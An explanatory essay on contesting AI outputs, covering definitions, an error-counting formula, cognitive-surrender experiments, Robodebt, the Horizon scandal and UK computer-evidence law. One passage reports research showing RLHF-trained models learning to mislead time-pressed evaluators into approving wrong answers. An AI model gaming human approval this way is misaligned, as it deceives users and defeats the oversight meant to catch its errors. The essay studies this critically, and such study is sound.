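# Contestability of AI Outputs: Why Unchallengeable Answers Are a Hazard and How to Keep Errors Open to Challenge

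## What it means to contest an AI output

Contestability is the ability to challenge an AI system's output effectively, so that people can find and correct wrong outputs. This adapts the definition in *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), the report of a workshop on automated decisions about individuals in American government, which defines contestability as "the ability to effectively challenge a decision". Replacing "decision" with "output" extends the definition to a chatbot's answer or an action taken by software. Long before AI, courts and public agencies had to tell people what they had decided about them and hear objections, and lawyers and computer scientists have since applied that expectation to software.

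People can contest a decision effectively only if they can tell what it rested on and the reviewer has the power to change it. An agency can print an appeals address on every letter and still fail to meet these conditions. A challenge may also have to address more than the model. Landau and colleagues list several ways an automated decision can go wrong: poor training data, automated rules that do not match the law, a mistaken or incomplete record about the individual, and an official who misreads an unclear recommendation. A statistical tool will also get some cases wrong even when no one makes a mistake.

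### One rejected loan

People often confuse contestability with explanation, justification and recourse. *Arguing with AI* (Diakopoulos, 2026) uses a bank loan to illustrate part of the distinction, and the same example shows how all four differ. Suppose a bank's AI system rejects an applicant because her debt payments take up 46% of her income and the bank's limit is 40%.

An explanation describes how the output came about. In this case, the applicant's figure of 46 is above the bank's limit of 40. A justification gives the reasons, drawn from law, policy or other norms, for considering the output acceptable. The bank might say that its responsible-lending policy forbids loans above the limit, partly to protect borrowers from debt they cannot afford. Recourse is what the applicant could change about her circumstances to get a different decision, for example by paying off her car loan and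 applying again. The bank could give her all three without ever considering whether it had made a mistake.

Contesting the refusal means arguing that it did. She might dispute the facts in the explanation by showing that the bank counted a loan she paid off last year. Or she might accept the 46% and dispute the justification, arguing that a fair-lending norm should override the bank's limit.

Recourse is the easiest of these to confuse with contestability, because both can end with the loan approved. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish the two by what the applicant believes. Someone seeking recourse accepts that she would not have repaid and changes her circumstances so that she will, while someone contesting the refusal believes she would have repaid. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations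 and the Scope of Contestability*, add that recourse concerns the next decision and assumes cooperation, while contestation concerns the last one and is adversarial. The two also require different information. Recourse advice has to concern things the applicant can change, such as her savings, but a discrimination claim usually concerns things she can't, such as her race or age, so good recourse advice may not help with it at all.

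Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish two senses in which the bank could be wrong. Let p(x) be the true probability that an applicant with features x repays, and let τ be the lowest probability at which the bank is willing to lend. The bank doesn't know p and can't be certain of x, so it uses a model's estimate p̂ and the features on file x̃, and lends if p̂(x̃) > τ. The refusal is "epistemically" contestable if the true values would have put her above the threshold, p(x) > τ. It is "normatively" contestable if she would in fact have repaid.

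A bank's refusal can be correct by its own standard even when the applicant would have repaid the loan. If the bank requires an 80% chance of repayment and an applicant's true chance is 70%, the refusal meets that standard, though seven in ten applicants like her would have repaid. A refused applicant never gets the chance to show whether she would have repaid, so most disputes over lending decisions will probably be about the data and the estimate.

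Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave out disputes about the norms themselves, such as whether 80% is too strict. This keeps their definitions precise but makes them narrower than what people contest in practice. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied 43 real disputes over AI and found that people contested the design of AI systems, the settings in which organisations used them and the practices around them, as well as single outputs.

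### What people contest, and what they can see

The loan refusal is a decision about a person, the decision subject, who may never have used the system or known that it existed. The system's output can settle the decision even when a human signs it. Landau and colleagues give the example of an applicant with a credit score of 580 and a rule that only scores above 580 qualify. The loan officer who applies the rule adds nothing, so the score is in effect the decision.

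An AI's answer to a user differs from a decision made about someone because the user can question it on the spot. A student who asks a chatbot about financial aid can ask where its answer came from. But if she believes a wrong answer and doesn't apply, there may be no decision for her to appeal.

Contestable outputs also include actions by agents, AI systems that carry out tasks through software tools without a person approving each step. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, describe agents that edit a shared code repository, submit forms or change a travel booking, sometimes one that includes another passenger. A successful challenge to such an action has to repair the action's effects. Restoring a file does not recall an email already sent, and a cancelled non-refundable ticket may call for compensation because nobody can reverse the cancellation.

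Whether someone can object to an output depends a good deal on what they can see. A user sees the request and the result. With an agent, the result is often a short report on a long chain of steps, and Shi and DiFranzo warn that the report can hide the step that mattered.

The decision subject usually sees less. Landau and colleagues describe someone on public benefits who is told of a cut in vague or bureaucratic language, with no relevant information about the reason. In a care assessment for Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, a nurse filled in 286 answers, but only 60 affected the result. A claimant who found a mistake in the form had no obvious way of knowing whether it was in one of the 60. People affected by an agent's action can know even less. A colleague may notice that a record has changed without knowing that an agent changed it.

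The deployer is the organisation that uses a system, and the provider is the one that builds it. The deployer's staff see the case file as well as the output, and they often have information about the case that the model lacked. But they may not be able to inspect the system's workings, particularly where the provider claims trade secrecy. Diakopoulos, drawing on work by Veluwenkamp and Buijsman, notes that staff who judge a challenge need both access to the reasons for an output and the authority to act on them.

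An auditor can compare many cases, which helps because one refused applicant cannot tell from her own letter whether the bank refuses everyone in her neighbourhood. Shi and DiFranzo say that an auditor of AI agents needs the permissions in force, the version of the policy that applied, the retained decisions and the origin of the data. But an auditor can examine only what somebody kept and was willing or obliged to hand over.

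### The steps of a challenge

Diakopoulos sets out an idealised challenge in six steps. With the loan filled in, they run as follows:

1. Discovery of the harm: the system produces the refusal and the applicant learns of it.
2. Explanation: she asks how the refusal came about and receives the 46% figure and the 40% limit.
3. Weighing a challenge: she compares the figure with her own papers, and with any documentation or audits she can find, and decides whether to go on.
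4. Making the argument: she objects that the bank has counted a closed loan.
5. The system's reply: the system, or the bank on its behalf, may answer with a justification, such as the lending policy.
6. Resolution: someone judges the argument, and either the refusal stands or something changes, in her case or in the system.

Discovery is trivial for a loan, since the bank has to tell the applicant something. It is much harder when the system works in the background of an official's decision, so Landau and colleagues treat notifying people that a system played a part as a precondition for everything else.

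The fourth step leaves open how much proof she needs. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision, and they base their definition of contestability on the lower standard, a serious possibility of error. A letter confirming that the loan is closed would meet that standard, but overturning the refusal would require a corrected ratio below 40%. A bank that demanded the stronger evidence before opening a review would shut out applicants who need the review to see the bank's figures.

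With a chatbot, the whole sequence can take only a few messages. The model gives the answer, explains it and replies to the objection, and the user has to judge the result alone. Agents raise the same problem because, as Shi and DiFranzo point out, the system that acted may also explain and validate its own action. Diakopoulos argues that AI systems cannot and should not judge these arguments, because the arguments involve norms as well as facts.

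Real disputes are messier than the six steps. In the cases that Pi and colleagues studied, a first challenge typically led to a response from the institution, then a new challenge, and so on, sometimes for years. Institutions denied responsibility, played down the harm, restricted the channels for complaint or made tactical concessions. The researchers picked well-documented, high-impact cases, so we can learn little from them about ordinary complaints that end after one letter. But the idealised steps assume that the applicant can make the bank answer her, and these cases show that she may not be able to. Sometimes the law gives her that power, but often she has to get it from a union, a campaign group or the press.

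### Appeal afterwards or design from the start

People who agree that AI outputs should be contestable disagree about what should be open to challenge. Some mean that a person can appeal an output once it exists. Others mean that the builders made the system itself open to challenge throughout its life, starting before it produced any output.

The best evidence on how widely people hold each view comes from a 2019 Australian government consultation on a draft AI ethics framework, which made contestability one of its eight principles. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analysed the 65 of 116 published submissions that mentioned contesting, appeal, redress or similar terms. Most of these submitters saw contestability as something that happens after a decision, through the internal reviews, ombudsmen, tribunals and courts that already handle human decisions.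 National Australia Bank argued against distinguishing AI decisions from human ones. The AI Now Institute, an American research body, was one of the few to propose building due process into the systems themselves.

This finding is about expectations, mostly those of universities and companies, before chatbots and agents became widespread. The draft may also have steered respondents towards writing about appeals, since it mentioned "an efficient process" for challenges and "avenues for appeal".

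There is still a decent case for the appeal view. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes contestation as "a credible second look", meaning an impartial reconsideration on a fixed timetable, with an explanation and a remedy. An outsider can check whether a bank offers that. Huang and Grote also prefer a narrow definition, but their reason is that the information an applicant needs about her own refusal differs from the information that shows a model is fit to use on a whole population. A definition that covers both makes it harder to work out which safeguards to build.

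They mainly criticize Alfrink and colleagues' broad definition. *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), a later design study from the same group, restates it, describing contestable AI systems as "open and responsive to human intervention, throughout their lifecycle", with a procedural relationship between decision subjects and the people in control. The accompanying framework has five system features, including explanations and a way to request human review, and six development practices, such as outside oversight, so it does cover appeals. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025), which sorts the literature on this question, classes the framework as a combination of both views and gives the legal scholar Marco Almada as the example of the preventive one. Almada wants people to be able to dispute a system's assumptions and design choices before it decides anything about them.

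The strongest argument for starting early is Australia's "robo-debt" scheme, which Lyons and colleagues recount. For four years, the government matched welfare payments against tax returns by computer and automatically sent out debt notices. It pressed recipients to prove that they owed nothing, although the law put the burden of proof on the government. Some people appealed to a tribunal and won, but many others never appealed, and the scheme continued. The government conceded that the scheme was unlawful and agreed to refunds only after a class action. The successful appeals had corrected individual debts but left the source of the errors in place.

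The design view has weaknesses too. *Contestable Camera Cars* acknowledges that nobody had validated the framework and that it lacked guidance practitioners could readily apply. A bank could adopt several of the framework's practices and still give a refused applicant nowhere to send an appeal.

In practice, the appeal depends on how the system was designed before the applicant applied. Landau and colleagues insist that a contestable system must be able to reproduce a decision when it is challenged, giving the same output for the same inputs, which requires careful records and version control. If the bank has replaced its model by the time she appeals and kept no copy, no reviewer can rerun her application without the closed loan.

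Contesting an AI output depends largely on records. A log is a stored record of what a system received, did and returned. A trace links the log entries for one task so that a reader can follow each step, including calls to tools and other models. Observability is how far someone can reconstruct a system's behaviour from its records. *Auditable Agents* (2026) specifies what an auditor must be able to establish from such records to reach a defensible verdict on an agent: what the agent did, in what context, whether the action complied with a stated policy, which component was responsible, and whether the record itself is intact.

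Good records alone do not make a system contestable. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) observes that nobody can contest a rule or an input that was never recorded, but that a record creates neither a right to contest nor a procedure for doing so. Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 public documents about AI agents, most of them research papers. They found clear evidence of monitoring or traces in 37, but a clear route for challenging an action in only one, Alfrink and colleagues' general design framework, which does not describe an agent. A single coder did the main classification, and companies may have procedures they do not publish, so the count does not measure how agents in use perform.

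## Why an answer that cannot be challenged is a hazard in itself

A system may be right nearly all the time, so the claim that leaving people no way to challenge it does harm needs an argument. The argument has four steps, all of which the loan example can illustrate. Suppose the bank's software counted a loan that the applicant had already paid off, and she has nowhere to object.

### How a wrong output persists and spreads

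The bank's mistaken refusal of her loan stays uncorrected, and nothing else in the bank's routine is likely to expose the error, because the bank never lends to her and so never sees the repayments that would have contradicted its estimate. A forecaster who wrongly predicts rain finds out the next day, but a bank that wrongly refuses a loan or an employer that wrongly rejects a CV usually doesn't find out.

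She is also unlikely to be the only one. A tired loan officer who misreads a file makes one mistake, but software that fails to drop closed loans repeats the mistake for every applicant with a closed loan. *Artificial intelligence and the value of transparency* (Walmsley, 2020) gives two examples of repeated faults. Google Translate used to turn Turkish sentences with a gender-neutral pronoun into "he is a doctor" and "she is a nurse", because it had learned from web texts that followed the stereotype. Amazon built a recruitment tool that marked down CVs containing words related to women, because it had learned from past applicants who were mostly men. People noticed both faults. Google now offers several translations, and Amazon scrapped its tool. Anyone could see the pattern in Google Translate by typing in a sentence, but a woman whose CV a recruitment tool marked down would see only her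 own rejection.

Wrong outputs also affect later decisions. Another lender may ask the applicant whether anyone has refused her credit. If the bank trains its next model on the loans it made, the data will leave out everyone it wrongly turned away. AI agents can pass errors on even faster. One agent may write a wrong figure into a shared record, and another may act on it an hour later. By then, correcting the first output does not undo what was done because of it.

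The bank is also worse off when applicants can't challenge its decisions. The applicant knows that the loan is closed and would tell the bank for free. If forty people complained about closed loans in a month, someone would probably check the software. If nobody can complain, the bank can't tell whether silence means that its decisions are right or that people have given up. Having no way to complain is therefore a hazard even while the system works well, because the bank has one less way to find out if that changes.

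Walmsley tentatively suggests that when nobody can understand how a machine-learning system reached an output, the ability to challenge that output may be the best substitute. This is right for some errors. The applicant doesn't need to understand the bank's model to show that a loan is closed, but she would find it much harder to show that the model gave too much weight to her postcode.

### Counting the errors that remain

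A simple formula shows how much a challenge route is worth:

Uncorrected errors = N × e × (1 − n × c × u)

Here N is the number of decisions and e is the share of them that are wrong. Of the wrong decisions, n is the share that someone notices, c is the share of those noticed that someone contests, and u is the share of those contested that a reviewer corrects. The three shares multiply because someone must notice an error and contest it before a reviewer can correct it.

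In a hypothetical example, an agency makes 1,000,000 decisions and gets 2% of them wrong, which gives 20,000 errors. People notice half of the errors, contest 20% of those they notice, and win 80% of the cases they contest. The agency therefore corrects 8% of its errors (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8), or 1,600, and 18,400 remain. Even though reviewers correct most of the errors they see, 92% of all errors survive because only 10% reach review.

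A rival system with a 1.5% error rate and no way to challenge its outputs leaves 15,000 errors uncorrected, fewer than the first agency does now. But if the first agency raises its shares to 90%, 60% and 90%, it corrects 48.6% of its errors and leaves 10,280.

| Illustrative system, 1,000,000 decisions | Errors made | Errors corrected | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% wrong, weak challenge route | 20,000 | 1,600 | 18,400 |
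| 1.5% wrong, no challenge route | 15,000 | 0 | 15,000 |
| 2% wrong, strong challenge route | 20,000 | 9,720 | 10,280 |
| 1.5% wrong, strong challenge route | 15,000 | 7,290 | 7,710 |

The less accurate system matches its rival once it corrects a quarter of its errors. Better reviewers alone cannot achieve this, because even if they corrected every wrong decision that people contested, the agency would correct only 10% of its errors. Tripling the share of noticed errors that people contest, from 20% to 60%, would raise the share corrected to 24%. An agency in this position should address the errors that nobody contests before it tries to improve its hearings.

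The formula leaves out how serious each error is and the chance that reviewers will overturn a correct decision. If people contested 1% of the 980,000 correct decisions and reviewers wrongly reversed 5% of the contested ones, the challenge route would add 490 errors, offsetting nearly a third of the 1,600 that the weak route corrects.

The formula also treats each correction as separate, so it can understate the value of challenges. Suppose 12,000 of the 20,000 errors come from a single fault, spread evenly over the year. In the first tenth of the year the fault causes 1,200 wrong decisions, and at the weak rates above about 120 people contest them. If the agency reads those complaints together and repairs the fault, it prevents the other 10,800 errors. The year then ends with 8,464 uncorrected errors instead of 18,400, even though people complain and win at the same rates. The agency would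 lose this gain if it settled the 120 cases without comparing them.

### Would a more accurate system do instead?

One could object that the money is better spent on accuracy. Appeals are slow, take staff time, and help only the people who use them, while a lower error rate helps everybody. The arithmetic partly supports this. Halving the error rate from 2% to 1% with no challenge route would leave 10,000 errors, slightly fewer than the 10,280 that remain with the strong route. Where errors are small and soon come to light anyway, as with a misfiled email, accuracy alone may be enough.

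It is rarely necessary to choose between the two, though, and the bottom row of the table, which has both, is better than any other. An overall error rate also hides how errors are distributed among people. Suppose 1% of the population, 10,000 people, have an unusual work history that the system with 1.5% errors handles badly, getting 30% of their cases wrong. They account for 3,000 of its 15,000 errors. Everyone else faces an error rate of about 1.2%, and the overall rate still looks good despite the 30% rate in this group.

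Something like this happened with COMPAS, a commercial tool that several American states have used to score how likely defendants are to reoffend. Walmsley cites an analysis by Angwin and colleagues, who found that black people who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white people who did not reoffend to be labelled higher risk. The company treated its calculations as trade secrets, and some courts did not let defendants question the score as they could have questioned a witness. COMPAS wasn't especially accurate, so it is an imperfect test of the objection, but a more accurate tool could distribute its errors just as unevenly.

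People's ability to contest errors varies too. Suppose the 20,000 errors in the first example fall equally on two groups, and one group contests 35% of the errors it notices while the other contests 5%. The average is still 20%, and 18,400 errors still go uncorrected, but the first group gets 1,400 corrections and the second gets 200.

Accuracy can also fall unnoticed when employment patterns change, a data supplier alters a field, or a provider updates the model. If the 1.5% system's error rate rises to 3% halfway through the year, it makes 22,500 errors that year, more than remain uncorrected in the less accurate system with the weak challenge route.

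A careful operator would want both audits and challenges, because they find different faults. If an agency had staff recheck 1,000 random cases a month, a doubling of the overall error rate would probably show up within a few months. Errors concentrated in a small group would be harder to detect. A sample of 1,000 would contain about ten people with the unusual work history and perhaps three errors among them, too few to stand out. Staff who recheck a case using the same wrong file will also reach the same wrong result, whereas the person concerned may know that the file is wrong.

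### Why people accept wrong answers

All of this depends on people noticing errors and objecting to them. Recent experiments suggest that, with chatbots at least, they often don't.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, in place of both intuition and deliberate thought. They ran three preregistered experiments, with 1,372 participants and more than 9,500 trials, using puzzles where the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Gizmodo's *Cognitive surrender is a new and useful term* gives a typical example: if 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, how long do 100 machines take to make 100? The tempting answer is 100 minutes, but the correct one is 5. Participants could consult an AI assistant, and the researchers secretly controlled whether its answer was right or wrong.

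Participants consulted the assistant on more than half of the trials. In the first experiment, correct AI answers raised their accuracy by about 25 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by about 15, compared with people working without the assistant. Orland reports in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* that, across the experiments, participants accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time. Time pressure in the second experiment and payment with feedback in the third changed overall performance, but wrong answers still lowered their accuracy.

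Using the assistant also made people more confident, even when it had misled them. adipod's *Cognitive Surrender*, a commentary for software developers, reports a rise of 12 percentage points. This may matter more for contestability than the lost accuracy does, because someone who feels surer of a wrong answer has less reason to question it.

The 19.7% gives a rough idea of what the first share in the formula might be for a chatbot. If users caught only a fifth of its errors, four-fifths would remain even if every later step worked perfectly. However, the figure shouldn't be used directly as a forecast. The researchers chose trick questions, and the assistant was wrong about half the time, far more often than a good model would be on such puzzles. People may also look harder at an answer about their own benefits than at one about widgets. But someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar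 area of law often can't work out the right answer unaided, as participants could if they stopped to think.

Shaw and Nave also found more surrender among participants who trusted AI more, and among those who scored lower on fluid intelligence or on "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. A product that relies on its users to catch mistakes will therefore protect some of them much less than others.

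Shaw and Nave say that surrendering one's thinking to an AI "is not inherently irrational", since relying on a statistically superior system could give better results (quoted in *Research finds AI users scarily willing to surrender their cognition to LLMs*, 2026). This is the accuracy objection from the user's side. If an assistant is right 98 times in 100, a user who checks all 100 answers finds only two errors, and most people will sensibly stop checking. But if every user stops, nobody reports those errors, and the provider may go on producing them for everyone. So as a system becomes more accurate, its provider can rely less on users to find the remaining errors.

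Training can also make wrong answers harder to spot. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) examined reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Human evaluators had three to ten minutes to judge answers to reading-comprehension questions and programming tasks. The training did not make the models better at the tasks, but it made the evaluators more likely to approve wrong answers, by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming tasks. Nobody had told the models to mislead, but a model rewarded for approval can raise its score with wrong answers that look right, and the evaluators, short of time, could not always spot them.

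Those results came from 2024 models and hurried evaluators. Developers have since trained models increasingly on tasks with checkable answers, such as code that has to pass tests, which removes some of this pressure. This helps less with questions that have no answer key, including most of those that people dispute with a bank or a benefits office.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, from laypeople to experts, in four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. The AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The human experts had strong incentives to win, and the researchers conclude that training humans "does not appear to close that gap" (quoted in Clark 2026, *Import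 AI 462*).

The experiments tested persuasion in text, not the defence of errors, so they don't show that chatbots talk people out of justified complaints. But they are relevant to who should answer a complaint. If the system that produced an output also replies to the objection, a person with a sound case has to argue against something that argues better than a debate champion. A human reviewer who reads the system's defence of its own decision is exposed to the same skill. In practice, though, models often give way too easily when users push back.

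### Robodebt

Two public scandals show this hazard on a large scale, although neither involved modern AI. Australia's Robodebt scheme applied a fixed arithmetical rule to government data, and the UK Post Office's Horizon system was accounting software. They are useful examples because the faults were simple, the consequences are well documented, and both operators kept trusting a computer's output for years after people had told them it was wrong.

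Lyons and colleagues used Australia's Robodebt scheme to show the limits of appeals. The scheme began in the mid-2010s to recover overpaid welfare. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office held only annual totals, so the government's computers divided a person's yearly income by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported.

In an invented but typical case, a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in all, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She truthfully reports no income while claiming. The computer spreads the A$26,000 over the whole year, which comes to A$1,000 a fortnight, and flags her for concealing income in all 13 of the fortnights when she had none. Averaging is harmless for someone with a steady wage, but it fails for people with irregular work, who are the people likely to move on and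 off benefits.

Before the scheme, officials had treated such mismatches as a reason to investigate. Now the mismatch became the debt unless the recipient disproved it, often with payslips from several years earlier. People who had moved house might never see the letter. The government then acted on the output by passing debts to private collectors and taking money out of tax refunds. When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, asserted against some 433,000 people.

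Complaints did reach the government. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaged income could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients could not cite them and the department kept averaging. Anyone who saw only the results of those appeals would have thought the system was correcting itself.

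In November 2019, in a court case brought by Deanna Amato, a recipient, the government conceded that a debt based on averaging was not valid. The royal commission that investigated the scheme called it "neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 report. In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

More complaints might not have ended Robodebt sooner. The royal commission found that government lawyers had doubted the legality of averaging before the scheme began, so at least some officials already had the information that an appeal would have given them. Complaints and appeals can give an organisation evidence of a fault, but the organisation can still ignore that evidence.

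### Horizon

The Post Office introduced Horizon into its branches around 1999. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran most of those branches, had contracts that made them responsible for missing money. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded that they pay it. Many paid from their savings. The Post Office could bring its own prosecutions, and it took others to court.

Some of the shortfalls were false losses created by bugs in Horizon. The High Court later found that sub-postmasters had no way to record in the system that they disputed a figure. They could call a helpline, and a number of them remembered being told that nobody else had the problem. Each of them could see one branch, and only the Post Office and Fujitsu, which supplied the software, could compare branches and see how many people were reporting unexplained losses.

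Between 1999 and 2015, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on evidence from the Horizon software, compared with 90 convictions in the previous 11 years. The yearly rate had risen about sevenfold, which might have made someone ask whether sub-postmasters had become so much more dishonest. But an organisation that trusted its software could read the increase as proof that Horizon was catching thieves.

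Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, did challenge the system. When the Post Office prosecuted her for stealing about £74,000, her defence argued that Horizon might be at fault. In 2010 the jury convicted her, and the judge sent her to prison for 15 months while she was pregnant. Her challenge had given the Post Office a reason to examine its software, but after the trial one of its lawyers wrote to colleagues that he hoped the result would discourage other defendants from joining the "Horizon bashing bandwagon".

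The correction came from outside the Post Office. Computer Weekly, a trade magazine, published the stories of seven sub-postmasters in 2009. A group of 555 sub-postmasters later sued, and in 2019 the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. Parliament quashed the convictions by statute in 2024, after a television drama had made the scandal famous and nearly a quarter of a century after the first convictions. Lord Beamish, a Labour peer who had campaigned for the sub-postmasters, said in a House of Lords debate in March 2026 that the Post Office had spent over £100 million of public money defending its position (*Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, Parallel Parliament, 2026).

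The dispute continues over Capture, a faulty floppy-disk program that some branches used before Horizon. Beamish told the Lords that the first Capture conviction had gone to the Court of Appeal and that the Post Office was opposing the appeal. The convicted woman had died, and her elderly husband was waiting for the outcome. In June 2026, Flinders reported in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* that an influential group had told the Post Office there was a "clear case" that the Capture convictions were unsafe.

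### The presumption that computers work

A change in English law made the sub-postmasters' position worse. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to show that a computer had been working properly before they could rely on what it produced. The Law Gazette recounts that the Post Office was among those who objected, because prosecutions could fail over technical requirements, and that the objection succeeded. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997, and Parliament passed it in 1999.

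Courts fell back on the common-law presumption that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it was not. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums this up as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise. The presumption puts the burden of showing a fault on the defendant, who knows least about the machine. A defendant can rebut it in principle, but the evidence is in error logs and bug reports that belong to the operator, and the defendant may not know what to ask for.

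There is a real argument for keeping it. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who wants reform, told the Lords that ministers had twice given her the same answer, quoted in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*: "Almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent". If prosecutors had to prove that every phone, till and breath-testing machine worked, trials would slow down and guilty people might escape on technicalities. Kidron replied that if computer evidence is so pervasive, keeping it from standing above the law matters even more.

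There are options between presuming that all computer evidence is reliable and requiring proof every time. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have restored section 69. By March she had replaced it with a narrower version, which would have abolished the presumption but admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, nobody could reasonably challenge it, or the court was satisfied it was reliable. Prosecutors would not have had to prove reliability in routine cases. In the same debate Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer and another long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, read out comparisons that the minister had sent him. France requires parties to show that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process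 for authentication. He said the criminal courts in those countries had not ground to a halt.

Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment because the government preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. Arbuthnot accepted this somewhat reluctantly and noted that it left the presumption in place. Kidron asked how a person harmed by a glitch would make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence.

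The reform has moved slowly since. The minutes of the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026) record its approval of draft changes for ministers to discuss with the peers who had taken part in the debate, and its concern about the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked. The draft aims to make parties comply with existing statutory rules on hearsay, including evidence that a computer has derived from information people typed in. That could expose some bad evidence earlier, but it would not reverse the presumption. The committee's next set of amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, made on 29 June, did not change the part of the rules on hearsay.

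Modern AI makes the presumption harder to defend. "Operating correctly" has a fairly clear meaning for a till that adds up sales. But a face-matching system or a language model can run as its developers intended and still give a wrong answer, because its outputs are based on probabilities. In its response to the government's call for evidence, the academic project Probable Futures proposed three levels of scrutiny: the most for complex probabilistic systems, less for semi-automated tools, and the least for regulated devices that follow fixed rules. Under such a scheme, a court could still accept an ordinary till receipt without argument but ask a prosecutor to show how often a face-matching system is wrong.

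## Where challenges fail

A challenge can stall at several points between a wrong output and its correction, and the fix depends on where it stalls. A bank that refuses applicants without saying why should start by giving reasons in its letters. That won't help an applicant whose bank has already agreed that her old loan is closed but hasn't removed it from her file.

### Five points of failure

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, sorts the failures into five types, in the order in which a challenger would meet them.

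A person may get no reasons for a decision. If a lender rejects an application without explanation, the applicant can't tell whether the lender made a mistake. The remedy is a duty to explain, such as the American rule that lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit. Stewart argues that research and regulation concentrate on this failure and give the other four much less attention.

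A rejected loan applicant may also get reasons without evidence. The lender cites "insufficient credit history", but she can't check which records it counted, compare herself with similar applicants or find out whether a correction would have changed the result. She needs access to evidence, which could include a right to test the system with altered inputs.

Evidence is of little use to people who have nowhere to present it. A platform may tell a user exactly when it removed their post and still have no appeal process, which Stewart would make compulsory.

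In a forum without standards, users can appeal, but nobody has defined what makes an appeal succeed. Reviewers can reject any argument, and two people with the same complaint can get opposite answers. Publishing criteria and requiring reviewers to follow past decisions would help.

The last failure is having standards without remedies, as when a credit bureau admits that an entry is wrong but doesn't update the record. The solution is to require organisations to put things right, both for the individual and in the system that produced the error, and to penalise those that obstruct.

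A tester can diagnose a system by taking a past output that everyone now accepts was wrong and trying to get it corrected using only what the affected person had at the time. In the loan example, the tester would ask whether the refusal letter mentioned debt, whether the applicant could obtain the list of loans behind the 46%, who would receive her objection and had the power to act on it, what she would have to prove, and how long the closed loan would then stay on her file. The test should continue past the first failure, because the applicant would still face the next one after the first was fixed. If the bank discloses its list of loans but has nobody to hear complaints, she will be able to prove its mistake but not get it corrected.

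The test also needs a step before these five, which start with someone who already knows about the decision and wants to object. In the million-decision example above, most errors went uncorrected because people never noticed or contested them.

### What 168 legal cases show

To see how much evidence matters, Stewart collected 168 legal cases from 2012 to 2025, in areas including hiring, credit, housing, policing and public benefits. The cases include lawsuits, regulators' investigations and formal complaints. He recorded whether the challengers had obtained full evidence (the system's inputs and outputs, plus either its logic or comparable cases), partial evidence such as outputs or a visible pattern, or no evidence. A win meant a judgment or injunction for the challengers, a regulator's finding, or a settlement of at least $50,000.

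| Access to evidence | Won | Lost | Unresolved | Share of resolved cases won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

Among resolved cases, challengers with some evidence won 101 of 109, and those without any won 1 of 11. The one win without evidence came in California in 2021, where the state's unemployment agency had locked many people out of their benefits and yielded to public outcry and pressure from legislators.

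Explanations made no visible difference to whether challenges succeeded. Among challengers who had evidence, those who had received a detailed explanation won 34 of 36 cases, and those who had received none won 33 of 35. Four challengers had a detailed explanation but no evidence, and all four lost. In one successful case, the evidence was a comparison across applicants, which showed that hiring software used by iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, filtered out older people. The American employment regulator won $365,000 from the company.

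Challengers with full evidence did slightly worse than those with partial evidence. All six losses in the full-evidence group were in suits against online platforms. Stewart attributes these losses to Section 230, an American law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. He infers that a challenger needs both the evidence and a law that recognises her claim. More disclosure can't help a challenger who lacks such a law.

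The platform cases are weaker support for this than they look. Courts dismissed them at the opening stage, before the parties exchange evidence, so calling the access "full" overstates it. In *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the Supreme Court ruled that the claim failed under anti-terrorism law and did not rely on Section 230. Legal immunity is still a real barrier, because it defeats a claim however good the evidence is.

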